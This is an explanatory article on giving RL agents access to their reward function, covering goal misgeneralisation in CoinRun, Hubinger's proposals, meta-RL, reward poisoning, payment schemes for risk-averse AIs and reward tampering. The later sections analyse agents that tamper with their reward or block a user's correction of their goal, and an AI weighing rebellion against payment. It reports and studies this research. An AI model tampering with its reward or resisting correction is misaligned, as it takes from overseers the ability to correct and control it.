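# Giving Trained Agents Access to Their Reward Function: Steering, Interpretability and Control

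## What a trained agent normally knows about its reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a conversation. A rule called the reward function assigns numbers to what the agent does, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Usually the training algorithm receives these numbers, but the part of the agent that picks actions receives neither the numbers nor the reward function, even when the designers wrote that function themselves in a few lines of code.

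Researchers have also proposed and built agents that do receive their reward function, in forms such as a running score, a set of weights, a logical formula or a description in English. If such an agent acts on what it receives, people could read that input to find out what the agent is pursuing, and edit it to change the agent's behaviour after training. The agent might also learn to pursue the score and neglect the task.

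### The training loop

At each time step, the agent takes an action *a*, and the environment moves from its current state *s* to a new state *s′*. The *policy* π is the learned rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions. It is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The *reward function* R takes *s*, *a* and *s′* and returns a number. The numbers it returns as the agent acts are the *reward signal*.

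Training aims at a high *return*, which is the total reward over an episode (one play of a game, say), with later rewards counting for less:

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.999, a common setting, a reward 1,000 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

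Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, describes training as a loop. The policy plays a batch of episodes, and separate code applies the reward function to them to work out how good the actions were. Gradient descent then shifts the network's weights slightly to make the good actions more likely and the bad ones less likely, and the loop repeats with the updated network. Nothing in this loop passes the reward to the policy as information. In place of the common analogy of giving a dog a biscuit when it sits, Ringer suggests imagining that we ask a hundred dogs to sit, breed from the ones that do and kill the others. Over time this produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog has ever had a biscuit. The analogy is loose, since gradient descent adjusts one network and does not choose among a hundred, but it correctly shows the reward as something outside the agent.

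Mikulik (2019), in *Utility ≠ Reward*, had drawn a related distinction between what a process optimises a thing for and what the thing itself optimises. Manufacturers optimise bottle caps heavily, but a bottle cap pursues nothing. Evolution selected humans for replication, yet few people care about replication as such. If they did, Mikulik remarks, sperm and egg donation would be far more popular. A trained policy could likewise pursue nothing, or pursue something other than its reward. Mikulik doubts that it pursues its reward because the reward adjusts the policy between actions and plays no part in choosing any one of them, and "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". This slightly overstates the case, because a policy could come to contain an accurate copy of the reward function without ever receiving it. Mikulik acknowledges this possibility and calls it the best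 that designers can hope for.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner expects that trained agents will mostly not be reward optimisers, defined as agents that reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward, and so should produce agents that seek it, by arguing that training selects just as hard for anything that always accompanies reward. If reward arrives exactly when the agent reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for obtaining reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. Turner also argues that reward is a schedule of reinforcement that shapes the network, not a measure of how good an outcome is. A note Turner added in 2023 restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not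 have it plan with a model of the world. Turner also had not worked out what changes when RL starts from a language model, as it does for chat assistants.

Much of this reasoning assumes that the model has no access to its reward. Ringer argues that training will not produce the goal "get more reward" because the model never receives reward as an input. That argument no longer applies once reward is an input.

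### Two reward functions that fit the same training

Suppose the designers want the agent to pursue a reward function R, and another function R′ gives the same number as R at every step the agent takes in training. The training algorithm uses only those numbers from the reward function, so replacing R with R′ and keeping the same random seed would produce the same updates and the same finished network. Training therefore cannot favour an agent that pursues R over one that pursues R′. If the two functions differ in a situation that training never covered, something other than the reward determines what the agent does there.

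The two functions do not even have to agree on every number. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a training level "non-distinguishing" when every policy that is optimal for the proxy R′ on that level is also optimal for the intended R:

argmax V(π; R′) ⊆ argmax V(π; R)

Levels like this never provide a training signal against pursuing the proxy perfectly.

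The inductive bias of the network and the algorithm, meaning their tendency to arrive at some solutions before others, determines which goal the agent learns. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect the agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or is rewarded more often along the way. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, offer the rule of thumb that policies more readily learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. That seems reasonable, but it cannot predict which of two goals a policy will learn when both correlate perfectly with reward.

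Mikulik describes a hypothetical agent that is trained on mazes whose exit door is always red, then moved, with its weights frozen, to mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. The agent might find the blue doors, break down and twitch or walk into walls, or go competently to a red object in every maze. The last outcome is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent that behaved well in training competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. An agent that twitches has instead lost its competence, which is usually less worrying. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from exploiting a badly written reward function, where the agent scores well, because an agent that has misgeneralised scores badly on a reward function that may be correct.

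Because "competent" and "goal" are vague words, Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test. They compute the probability of the agent's path τ under a mixture of goal-seeking agents, p_agt(τ), and under a mixture of arbitrary fixed rules of behaviour, p_dev(τ). The policy has misgeneralised if its reward at test time is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, paths that headed for the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while paths of aimless wandering had a probability of 0.0674. However, the researchers constructed those paths by hand, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable as environments grow.

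### CoinRun

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between that kill on contact. The level ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 steps, and the coin is the only source of reward.

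Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The coin always lay against the right-hand wall, so R ("get the coin") and R′ ("get to the right-hand end") coincided on those levels. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. It still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

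Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, reran the experiment over 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin 59.13% of the time, while a crude baseline that cycles through three rightward moves and ignores the coin got it 55.50% of the time. Most of the coins happened to be on the way. The gap of 3.63 points could simply come from the trained agent dying less often. In one level, the agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

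Armstrong and colleagues also tested a remedy called ACE, which uses unlabelled footage from the new levels to produce two candidate reward functions. A person then chooses between them from a pair of images. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. The missing information in this case was one bit, the choice between R and R′. ACE is proprietary, and Armstrong works at Aligned AI, the company behind it, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

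Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic method, which trains an actor (the policy) together with a critic that estimates how much return to expect from the current situation. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate, while being at the end of the level raised it a great deal. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 episodes that reached it. The actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "be at the wall", although both were trained on the same reward.

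The CoinRun experiment was small, at about 30 GPU-hours per training run. Langosco and colleagues describe their results as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. The results show that it can happen, but give little evidence of how often it happens in larger systems. The failure is also easy to prevent in this game once someone knows to vary the coin's position. Randomising the position in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replicated the failure and found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

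Other tasks need more levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in three maze tasks and varied the share of levels in which the two goals called for different behaviour. Ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the tasks and about 1% in the third. In theory, if returns lie between 0 and 1 and only one level in a hundred separates the goals, a policy that always follows the proxy loses at most 0.01 of its average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may well settle on that policy. Their remedy lets an adversary pick the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. This worked at shares where ordinary training failed, though not in every case, and it requires that levels separating the goals either appear occasionally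 or can be created by the adversary's edits.

All these training remedies add situations in which R and R′ differ, and somebody has to find those situations or build a search that finds them. Designers who have R as code, or can write it down, can also get the missing information from R itself.

### Four forms of reward access

An agent has *reward access* when its policy, and not only the training algorithm, receives the reward signal or a statement of the reward function. Hypothetical versions of CoinRun can illustrate each form.

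The designers can put the reward in the observation, for example by printing the previous step's reward in a corner of the screen, as Hubinger proposed in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019). In CoinRun this would be nearly useless within a single level, because the display would read 0 until the agent touched the coin, which ends the level. Such a display is more useful in tasks where rewards arrive often.

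They can also let the network query a reward function. The network submits a situation, which may be hypothetical, and receives a score. For example, "character on the coin, halfway along" returns 10, while "character at the right-hand wall, no coin" returns 0. These two queries are enough to distinguish R from R′ without new training levels, provided the network has learned to make queries and act on the answers.

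Reward weights are a more compact input. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum,

R_w = w₁ × (touches the coin) + w₂ × (reaches the right-hand end),

and the policy receives the pair w = (w₁, w₂) alongside the screen. If training draws a new w for each episode, the result is a *reward-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, w), which learns to act well under whichever weights it gets. A person could then try to send the finished agent to the coin with w = (1, 0) or to the wall with w = (0, 1). Changing a trained agent's behaviour through an input in this way, without further training, is *run-time steering*.

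Finally, the designers can describe the reward in words. For CoinRun, the description could be "collect the coin, wherever it is". For a language model that writes code, the designers could state in the prompt that hidden tests will score the program.

None of this automatically removes the R and R′ problem. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, then w = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1) both reward the same run to the right, and the policy can ignore w without losing reward. The network has to learn from samples what a specification means for behaviour, and it can get that wrong on new levels just as it can get the goal wrong. Descriptions in words may help, since a language model has been trained on the word "coin" in many contexts before RL begins, but whether that is enough has to be tested.

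### Asking for an amount of reward

One well-known kind of agent looks as if it belongs with these and does not. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on recorded episodes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes the method as offline RL, meaning RL from recorded data. An episode becomes a sequence of states, actions and "returns-to-go", the return-to-go being the total reward still to come at that point. The network learns to predict the next action:

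π(aₜ | recent states, recent actions, recent returns-to-go)

When the agent runs, a person enters a desired return, and the network produces actions like those that preceded such a return in the recordings. The desired return falls as the agent collects reward, so some of the reward signal reaches the network. *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* (2024) describes this number as a measure of distance to the target.

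However, the desired return specifies only an amount of reward, not what earns it. A Decision Transformer trained on the original CoinRun levels could receive a desired return of 10, and that input would be the same whether the 10 came from reaching the coin, as under R, or the wall, as under R′. Entering a different number could not redirect the network from coins to walls, because 0 only specifies a worse performance at whatever the recordings rewarded. *DT-JEPA* (2026) cites later variants that replace the return with future states or other features of the episode, and a desired future state does partly specify what the agent should bring about.

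### Three questions about any form of access

We can test whether an agent's behaviour follows a changed specification by freezing its weights, editing the specification and observing what it does. An agent whose behaviour changes to match has a *referenced goal*, which it takes from its input, while one that carries on as before has an *internalised goal*, fixed in its weights. Success on a specification close to those used in training is weaker evidence of a referenced goal than success on a new one, for the same reason that the CoinRun agent's training score did not predict where it would go when the coin moved.

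People may not be able to read the agent's full objective from the specification, because an agent can respond to edits and still pursue something else as well, such as a habit of moving right that shows only when the coin is on the left. In the CoinRun experiment, the critic was the component that came closest to a readable statement of what the agent valued, but anyone who relied on it would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

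Access may encourage an agent to game its reward, either by *reward hacking* (scoring well under the reward as written while failing the intended task) or by *reward tampering* (altering the process that computes or delivers the reward). Ngo and colleagues point out that tampering can earn a high score under any reward function, even a flawless one, so training could reinforce a goal such as "maximise the number the supervisor records". According to Turner, the most direct way for training to produce an agent that cares about reward is to strengthen decisions that already refer to reward. Showing the agent its score, or describing the grader (whatever scores the model's output) in the prompt, makes such decisions more likely.

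## The 2019 proposals: a reward function inside the network, a reward signal in the observation

Ordinary training cannot rule out R′ because it uses R only to score the situations the agent encounters. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, asked what else designers could do with a reward function they know. He listed several ways to build R into the network or its inputs, and separately proposed an experiment in which experimenters show the agent its reward and then falsify the reward it sees.

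### Building the known function into the agent

Hubinger credits Nevan Wichers with the idea of placing a differentiable copy of R inside the network during training, so that the network can query it. "Differentiable" means the training algorithm can calculate how small changes to a query would change the score. If R is smooth, the network could also obtain the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest.

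Querying the copy of the reward function helps only if the network acts on the results, and ordinary CoinRun training does not encourage this. As long as the coin is always at the wall, a network can get full reward by running right and ignoring the copy. The designers would need tasks in which memorised behaviour fails and using the copy increases reward.

A critic in the discussion of Hubinger's list guessed that a built-in copy would make current networks harder to train. Another objection was that the network's planning part learns about R only from the answers to its own queries, so its plans fit any function that gives the same answers. Such a function could match R except in ranking highest the outcomes where the agent overwrites the memory holding its reward. A network that never queries such an outcome cannot rule this function out. The R and R′ problem therefore remains, although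 queries could cover far more situations than training levels do, since nobody has to build a level for each one.

Hubinger also suggested writing R with adjustable parameters, putting many copies in the network and letting training tune them, perhaps after a period in which they stay frozen. This was meant to bias the network towards algorithms that contain an objective like R, though he thought this version "pretty janky". Copies that start at R might well stay there, because training levels on which R and R′ agree do not push the parameters from one to the other. However, an accurate copy does not mean that the network pursues R, since the network may choose its moves without using the copy.

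The same difficulty affects his proposal to use interpretability tools, methods for working out what a network's internal activity represents. The designers would find the network's representation of reward and train it to match R. They would have to check the match in situations where R and R′ differ, and show that this representation controls the agent's actions. In CoinRun the critic valued the end wall while the actor ran straight through it, so correcting the critic's values might not have changed where the actor went.

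A language model could instead receive R in words, after finetuning teaches it to turn descriptions of reward functions into good actions. Hubinger also suggested stating R in mathematics, logic or code. A formula can state R less ambiguously than words, but the model must still be able to act on it when the coin is somewhere new.

His last suggestion builds on MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing system that plans by simulating sequences of moves in a learned model. Hubinger would keep the model's learned dynamics but replace its learned reward prediction with the true R, so that a simulated run to the coin scores 10 and a simulated run to a bare wall scores 0. Of his suggestions, this comes closest to settling by design whether the agent pursues R or R′. But MuZero's internal states are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning, and R can score them only if the designers can decode where the character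 and the coin are. MuZero also simulates only a limited number of moves and relies on a learned estimate of value beyond that. After training on levels with the coin at the wall, this estimate could favour the wall, and the agent could again pursue R′.

### Falsifying a reward that the agent can see

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* proposes an experiment that needs only the reward signal, which Hubinger calls "reward side-channels". The experiment is to train an agent that sees the previous step's reward as part of its observation, then change the reward it sees at test time and measure how far it keeps optimising the original reward or switches to the new one. Hubinger recommends a network with memory, so that the agent can keep track of its return over many steps.

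He wanted to learn whether agents tend to have internalised or referenced goals. An agent with an internalised goal should keep succeeding on the original reward or, if the strange input confuses it, fail on both the original and the altered reward. An agent with a referenced goal should fail on the original reward and succeed on the altered one.

A small gridworld illustrates these predictions. It is a row of seven squares numbered −3 to 3, with a green square at −3 and a blue square at 3. The agent starts at 0 and has 20 moves, each of them left, right or stay. During training, every move that ends on blue earns 1, all other moves earn 0, and a display shows the agent the reward for its last move. During testing, the display shows 1 for moves that end on green and 0 for all others, while the experimenters separately tally the original reward.

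| What the agent has learned | Behaviour at test | Original reward | Displayed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internalised goal | Reaches blue on move 3 and stays | 18 | 0 |
| Internalised goal, but the altered display confuses it | Wanders near the start | 0 | 0 |
| Referenced goal | Reaches blue on move 3, sees 0, crosses to green by move 9 and stays | 1 | 12 |

The agent with the referenced goal loses time because it sees a reward only after earning it, and its training gave it no reason to try green first. Hubinger's design includes a comparison with agents that see, before each move, the reward each action would bring. On square 2 of the original task, such an agent would see 1 beside "right" and 0 beside the other moves, and could pick the move with the largest number. But at the start all three numbers are 0, so it would still need to have learned which way to walk.

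Hubinger also proposes training agents that never see a reward. In the gridworld, such an agent would score 18 on the original reward whatever the experimenters did to the display, so it serves as a baseline for the other agents.

The test cannot show why an agent follows the display. Hubinger's notion of a referenced goal, which he calls "modeling", covers agents whose training has made them aim at something they find in the world. It also covers agents that comply with the training objective only so that training won't change their real goal. Both kinds of agent could follow an altered display while they believed they were still in training.

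### Why a fixed specification teaches nothing about a new one

If the agent sees the same statement of R throughout training, training does not determine what the agent will do after someone edits the statement.

Suppose the first layer of the network computes

h = f(Wx + Uz + b)

Here x is the screen, z is the reward specification, W and U are tables of weights, b is an adjustable constant called a bias, and f is a fixed function. If z has the same value z₀ in every training episode, Uz₀ + b is also a constant. Training can adjust this sum, but any split of it between Uz₀ and b produces the same behaviour and reward.

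Suppose we use the weights w from the earlier version of CoinRun, with z₀ = (1, 0) for "coin" and a single unit whose activity pushes the character to the right. If training ends with U = (1.5, u₂) and b = 0.5, the unit receives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. If a person then enters (0, 1) for "wall", the unit receives 0.5 + u₂. During training u₂ was always multiplied by 0, so its gradient was 0 and it still has its random starting value, which has nothing to do with walls. The unit receives 0.8 if that value is 0.3, and −0.4 if it is −0.9. If training had instead ended with U = (0, u₂) and b = 2, the agent would have behaved identically in training, and the edit might have changed very little.

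More generally, plain gradient descent can change U only in the direction of z₀, which leaves U = U_start + cz₀ᵀ for some vector c. The response to a new specification z₁ is then

Uz₁ = U_start z₁ + c(z₀ · z₁)

The first term comes from before training. The second depends only on how closely z₁ resembles z₀ as a list of numbers, and it is zero for (1, 0) and (0, 1). An edited specification is therefore close to meaningless for a network that started with random weights. A language model may respond sensibly to a new description, but only because of its earlier training on text. The direct remedy is to vary the specification and the reward together during training, as some designers of robot controllers have done.

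### A reward signal can be a clue to where the agent is

An observed reward signal varies during training, so the network can learn to use it, though what it learns may have little to do with goals. While R stays fixed, each displayed number depends only on what just happened in the environment. An agent that can already see its whole situation gains nothing from the number, and an agent with a partial view can use it to infer the rest. Neither agent needs to treat the number as its objective to perform well.

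Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, trained policies whose only input is the history of their rewards and actions. In the simplest task, Pointmass, the agent moves a point towards a target, and the reward rises as the distance shrinks. The agent can work out where it is by moving and noting how the reward changes. In two dimensions, it needs at least two exploratory moves before it can head straight for the target.

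These policies reached 95% of the performance of policies with access to the state in Pointmass, 70% in a car-racing game and 66% in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The car sometimes left the centre of the track, apparently to get a more informative reading, and then corrected its course. Position becomes harder to infer as dimensions are added. In Pointmass, the policies earned 98.73% of the maximum reward in one dimension but only 57.18% in six, while policies that saw the state stayed above 99%. The method also needs a reward that changes at nearly every step, because a reward given only at the goal, like CoinRun's, would give the agent no useful information about its state for most of the episode.

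Byrd and colleagues trained the policy partly to match the actions of an expert that could see the environment. In that part of the training, the observed reward served only as a sensor reading. The results therefore show that a network can depend heavily on an observed reward for navigation, but not that high reward is the network's goal.

This complicates Hubinger's test. Suppose the gridworld agent has learned only the rule "walk, turning round at each end, until the display reads 1, then stand still". With the display switched to green, it scores 1 on the original reward and 12 on the displayed one, the same scores as in the table for the agent with a referenced goal.

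One way to separate the two would be to restore the original display and add 1 to every reading, so that blue shows 2 and every other square shows 1. Going to blue would still maximise the displayed total, because adding the same amount to every move does not change which behaviour scores highest. The agent with the standing-still rule would stop on square 1 after its first move and earn no original reward. As a related check, Hubinger suggests replacing the observed reward during training with some function of it, such as the output of a randomly initialised neural network. If agents benefit just as much from the scrambled number, they are probably using it as a clue, since a high scrambled number need not mean a high reward.

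### Sharper judgement, and a stronger pull towards the reward itself

The idea of showing an agent its reward had come up shortly before, in the discussion under Mikulik's essay on utility and reward. A commenter imagined people with a small light in the corner of their vision that comes on whenever their actions increase the number or fitness of their descendants. By analogy, an agent that sees its reward would probably judge better which actions are promising. It would still have to plan for itself on hard tasks unless rewards came often, and the designers would eventually have to remove the signal if they wanted the agent to work unsupervised.

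The same commenter thought that access would also make tampering more likely. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly make them care about it directly. If they had had the light, they might have come to care about it, and later discovered that a physical device controlled it. An agent that sees its reward could likewise come to pursue the reward itself, while an agent without access would pursue the things that reward accompanies. Hubinger replied that he had been thinking about the same question, and published his list of experiments so that the commenter could see it.

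The same training can produce both effects, because learning to consult the number is a first step in Turner's account of how an agent comes to care about reward. But an agent that consults the number only to work out its own location has no obvious motive to falsify it, since a false reading would make it navigate worse. The tampering argument applies to agents that treat the number as something to increase, and the analogy with the light does not show how often training produces such agents.

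In a comment on *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Wei Dai objected that the phrase "RL agent" is ambiguous. Some people use it for any agent trained by an RL algorithm, while others use it for an agent that receives reward as an input and chooses actions to maximise it, such as AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Dai proposed calling the first kind "RL-trained agents" and the second "reward-maximisers". These terms make it easier to state the hypothesis that an RL-trained agent is less likely to become a reward-maximiser if it has no direct access to its step rewards during training. Hubinger agreed that "reward-maximiser" was the better term for the second kind.

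The light also had a practical problem, because in many games the only reward comes at the end, too late for the agent to use. A commenter on Mikulik's essay suggested joining several episodes into one, so that the agent could see rewards from earlier episodes while playing later ones. Researchers had already built agents like this in 2016, for a different purpose.

### Agents that must learn from the rewards they see

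Those researchers worked on meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave a network with memory its past rewards and actions, and a flag marking the end of each episode, alongside its usual observations. Each task lasts several episodes, and the network keeps its memory between them but starts each new task with its memory cleared. Training maximises total reward over all episodes of a task.

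Because the tasks differ in what they reward, an agent that ignores the observed rewards does badly. Duan and colleagues tested this on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several arms with unknown chances of giving a reward of 1. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained network earned 83.5 on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems, and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned less than the Gittins index (438.9 against 463.7). The same kind of network matched the Gittins index when they trained it to imitate that method's choices, so the shortfall came from the training algorithm rather than a limit on what the network could represent.

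In a separate set of bandit experiments, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, froze the agent's weights after training and tested it on 300 new problems. It still adapted to each one, using only the activity in its memory. When they removed only the reward input, performance fell to chance on every bandit task. This is strong evidence that a trained agent's behaviour can depend on an observed reward. In these tasks the reward is also the agent's only evidence of which arm is worth pulling, information that a fixed R could not provide.

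How the agent interprets that evidence depends on the family of tasks it trained on. Wang and colleagues also used pairs of arms whose chances of reward added up to 1, so a reward from one arm was evidence against the other. An agent trained only on such pairs could misjudge a new problem in which both arms are likely to give a reward. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the approach from these small networks to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, and describes how the weights change slowly across tasks while the network's internal activity adapts quickly within each one.

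These tests are not quite Hubinger's experiment, because the agent sees the same reward it is scored on. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a run of the experiment as he described it. In the closest work, *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) treat false rewards as an attack. They study a transformer that receives a record of its past states, actions and rewards and predicts the best next action. At test time, an attacker falsifies the rewards in some fraction of the steps, while the researchers score the agent on the true rewards.

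In the bandit version, the attacker adds a chosen amount to the reward from each arm. Suppose arm A's true average reward is 0.8 and arm B's is 0.4, and the attacker subtracts 1 from A's reward on half the steps. The agent then sees an average of 0.3 from A. If it trusts these rewards, it will settle on B and receive 0.4 less per pull on average than it would from A. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained the transformer against a population of such attackers, using the action that was actually best as the training target. They report that it clearly outperformed standard bandit algorithms, including some designed to withstand corrupted rewards.

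Their transformer learned to treat the observed reward as evidence that might be false. This helps against an attacker, but it would also stop a designer from redirecting the agent by changing that reward. The experiment differs from Hubinger's in two ways. The training tasks vary, which gives the agent a reason to follow observed rewards, and the attacker tries to lower the true return without steering the agent towards any particular new goal. It is still unknown how an agent trained under one fixed reward would respond to a falsified one.

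### Paying an agent according to its reward

A more recent proposal would show agents a transformed version of their reward, in the form of money. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that an AI with bad goals would prefer a fairly reliable small payment to a gamble on seizing power. It recommends aiming for the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

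where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. With α = 0.01, an AI that gives itself a 50% chance of successful rebellion, and a 51% chance of receiving its payment if it cooperates, would cooperate for about $394.

One of the suggested training methods, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning (PARL), leaves the reward function as it is and adds payments that the AI observes at every step. The trainers choose each payment so that the AI's utility rises in proportion to its discounted reward:

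u(Aₜ) − u(Aₜ₋₁) = βγᵗ⁻¹rₜ

Here Aₜ is the AI's wealth after step t, rₜ is the reward at that step, γ is the discount factor for rewards and β is a positive scaling constant. Summing over all steps gives u(A_T) = βG + u(A₀), where G is the return. A policy with a higher expected return therefore has a higher expected utility.

With α = 0.01, β = 0.1, no discounting and no initial wealth, the first unit of reward brings a payment of about $10.54, the second $11.78 and the fifth $18.23, because a richer AI needs more dollars for the same gain in utility. A tenth unit would require an infinite payment, so the trainers have to choose β small enough for the total reward the AI could earn.

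Suppose the AI can choose between a certain return of 4 and an even chance of 0 or 7. Ordinary RL favours the certain option, since 4 is more than 3.5. In money, the certain option pays about $51 and the gamble pays about $60 on average. An AI that maximised expected dollars would take the gamble and get less reward on average, so training would discourage it from maximising expected dollars.

Because the payments do not enter the reward, training would not penalize an AI for ignoring them. An AI that pursued the task and never looked at its balance would get as much return as one that cared about money in the recommended way. Their objectives rank every policy identically in training, so this is another case of R and R′. In operation, only the AI that cares about money would respond to an offer of payment. Forethought would let AIs spend what they earn, which gives an AI with almost any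 goal some reason to value money, but the formula does not guarantee that the AI will learn to value it.

The experiments so far test ways of producing risk aversion other than PARL. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues made the language model Qwen3-8B choose cautiously between low-stakes gambles, then tested it at very high stakes. According to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), they compared finetuning on example answers, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and adding a vector to the model's internal activations as it runs, and found that the caution partially carried over. Forethought, which counts this study among its own initial experiments, calls the carry-over substantial but imperfect. None of the three methods pays a model according to its reward and lets it watch the payments arrive, so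 PARL itself has not yet been tested experimentally.

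## Planning agents that hold their own reward function

Hubinger's variant of MuZero would score simulated futures with a reward function that people can read and replace. To the extent that the agent uses that function to choose its moves, people know what it is pursuing. However, an agent that plans ahead may foresee that people will replace the function, and may have reason to stop them. Whether it has such a reason depends on which function it uses to score the steps after the replacement.

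Most work on this question is mathematical. It assumes an ideal agent that always finds the best plan for a given objective, and works out what that objective gives the agent reason to do.

### Which function scores the future

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse agents that can influence their own reward function. Suppose an agent chooses an action at step k of an episode that ends at step m. Let Rₜ be the reward function in force at step t, and sₜ the state at that step. A standard RL agent maximises the expected value of

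Σ Rₜ(sₜ), summed over t = k+1, …, m

so each future step counts according to whichever function is in force by then. The alternative, which Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimisation (RF for "reward function"), is to maximise the expected value of

Σ Rₖ(sₜ), summed over the same steps

so the function in force now scores every future step.

The standard agent would gain from rewriting its reward function to return 100 in every state, because it would score its later steps with the rewritten function. An agent that optimises its current function would gain nothing, because it would still score the plan with Rₖ, which gives each state the same number as before. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea of optimising the current function to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

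To check arguments like this, they draw *causal influence diagrams*, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. Arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to one of its rewards. The standard agent's diagram contains such a path:

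action 1 → reward function at step 2 → reward at step 2

The path makes tampering a possible goal but not a certain one. For example, if the function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by tampering with it. Without such a path, tampering cannot be a goal.

Scoring every step with the current function removes this path but can leave a longer one:

action 1 → reward function at step 2 → action 2 → state at step 3 → reward at step 3, as scored by the function from step 1

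If people change an agent's reward function, the new function will determine the agent's later actions, and their results may score badly under the current function. An agent that plans for this has reason to keep its function unchanged. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable agents would generally protect their goals in this way. This reason disappears if the agent plans as though it will keep choosing actions by its current function, whatever people do to it. Everitt and colleagues call agents that plan for the change *TI-considering* and those that don't *TI-ignoring*. TI stands for time-inconsistency, the tendency to pursue different ends at different times.

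A TI-ignoring agent provably has no reason to influence its reward function under two assumptions. First, the function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Second, the function must score states without regard to which reward function is in force. If the function also carries no information about how the world works, then the only goal a TI-considering agent can provably have for its reward function is to preserve it.

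### A user who corrects the goal

A small example, simplified from a gridworld that Everitt and colleagues use, shows how much the designs differ. An agent has ten steps, and in each step it can push a rock, a diamond or one of each into a goal area. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but the reward function mistakenly gives 1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. After step 4, a user will correct it to give 1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock. The agent can use one step to permanently block the user's way. It can use another step to change the diamond setting so that rocks and diamonds both give 1.

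| Plan | Standard agent | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent | Score by the designers' intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the correction | 10 | −2 | 10 | 2 |
| Block the user | 9 | 9 | 9 | −9 |
| Block the user and make diamonds pay 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

If the standard agent allows the correction, it delivers four rocks and then six diamonds, each worth 1, for a total of 10. If it blocks the user, it loses one step and earns 9 from nine rocks. If it also changes the diamond setting, it loses two steps but earns 2 in each of the other eight, for a total of 16. The agent tampers because this last option earns the most.

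The TI-considering agent scores everything by the original function. If it allows the correction, it earns 4 for its rocks and expects to deliver six diamonds afterwards at −1 each, for a total of −2. It therefore blocks the user, and would do so even if that meant wasting all ten steps and scoring 0. It leaves the diamond setting alone because changing it would lead the agent to push a diamond along with every rock, and each pair is worth 0 by the original function.

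At step 1, the TI-ignoring agent plans to deliver ten rocks and assumes it will do so if it leaves the user alone. Blocking and tampering would only waste time, so it does neither, and the user makes the correction. From step 5 it delivers diamonds instead, which is the best of the three outcomes for the designers.

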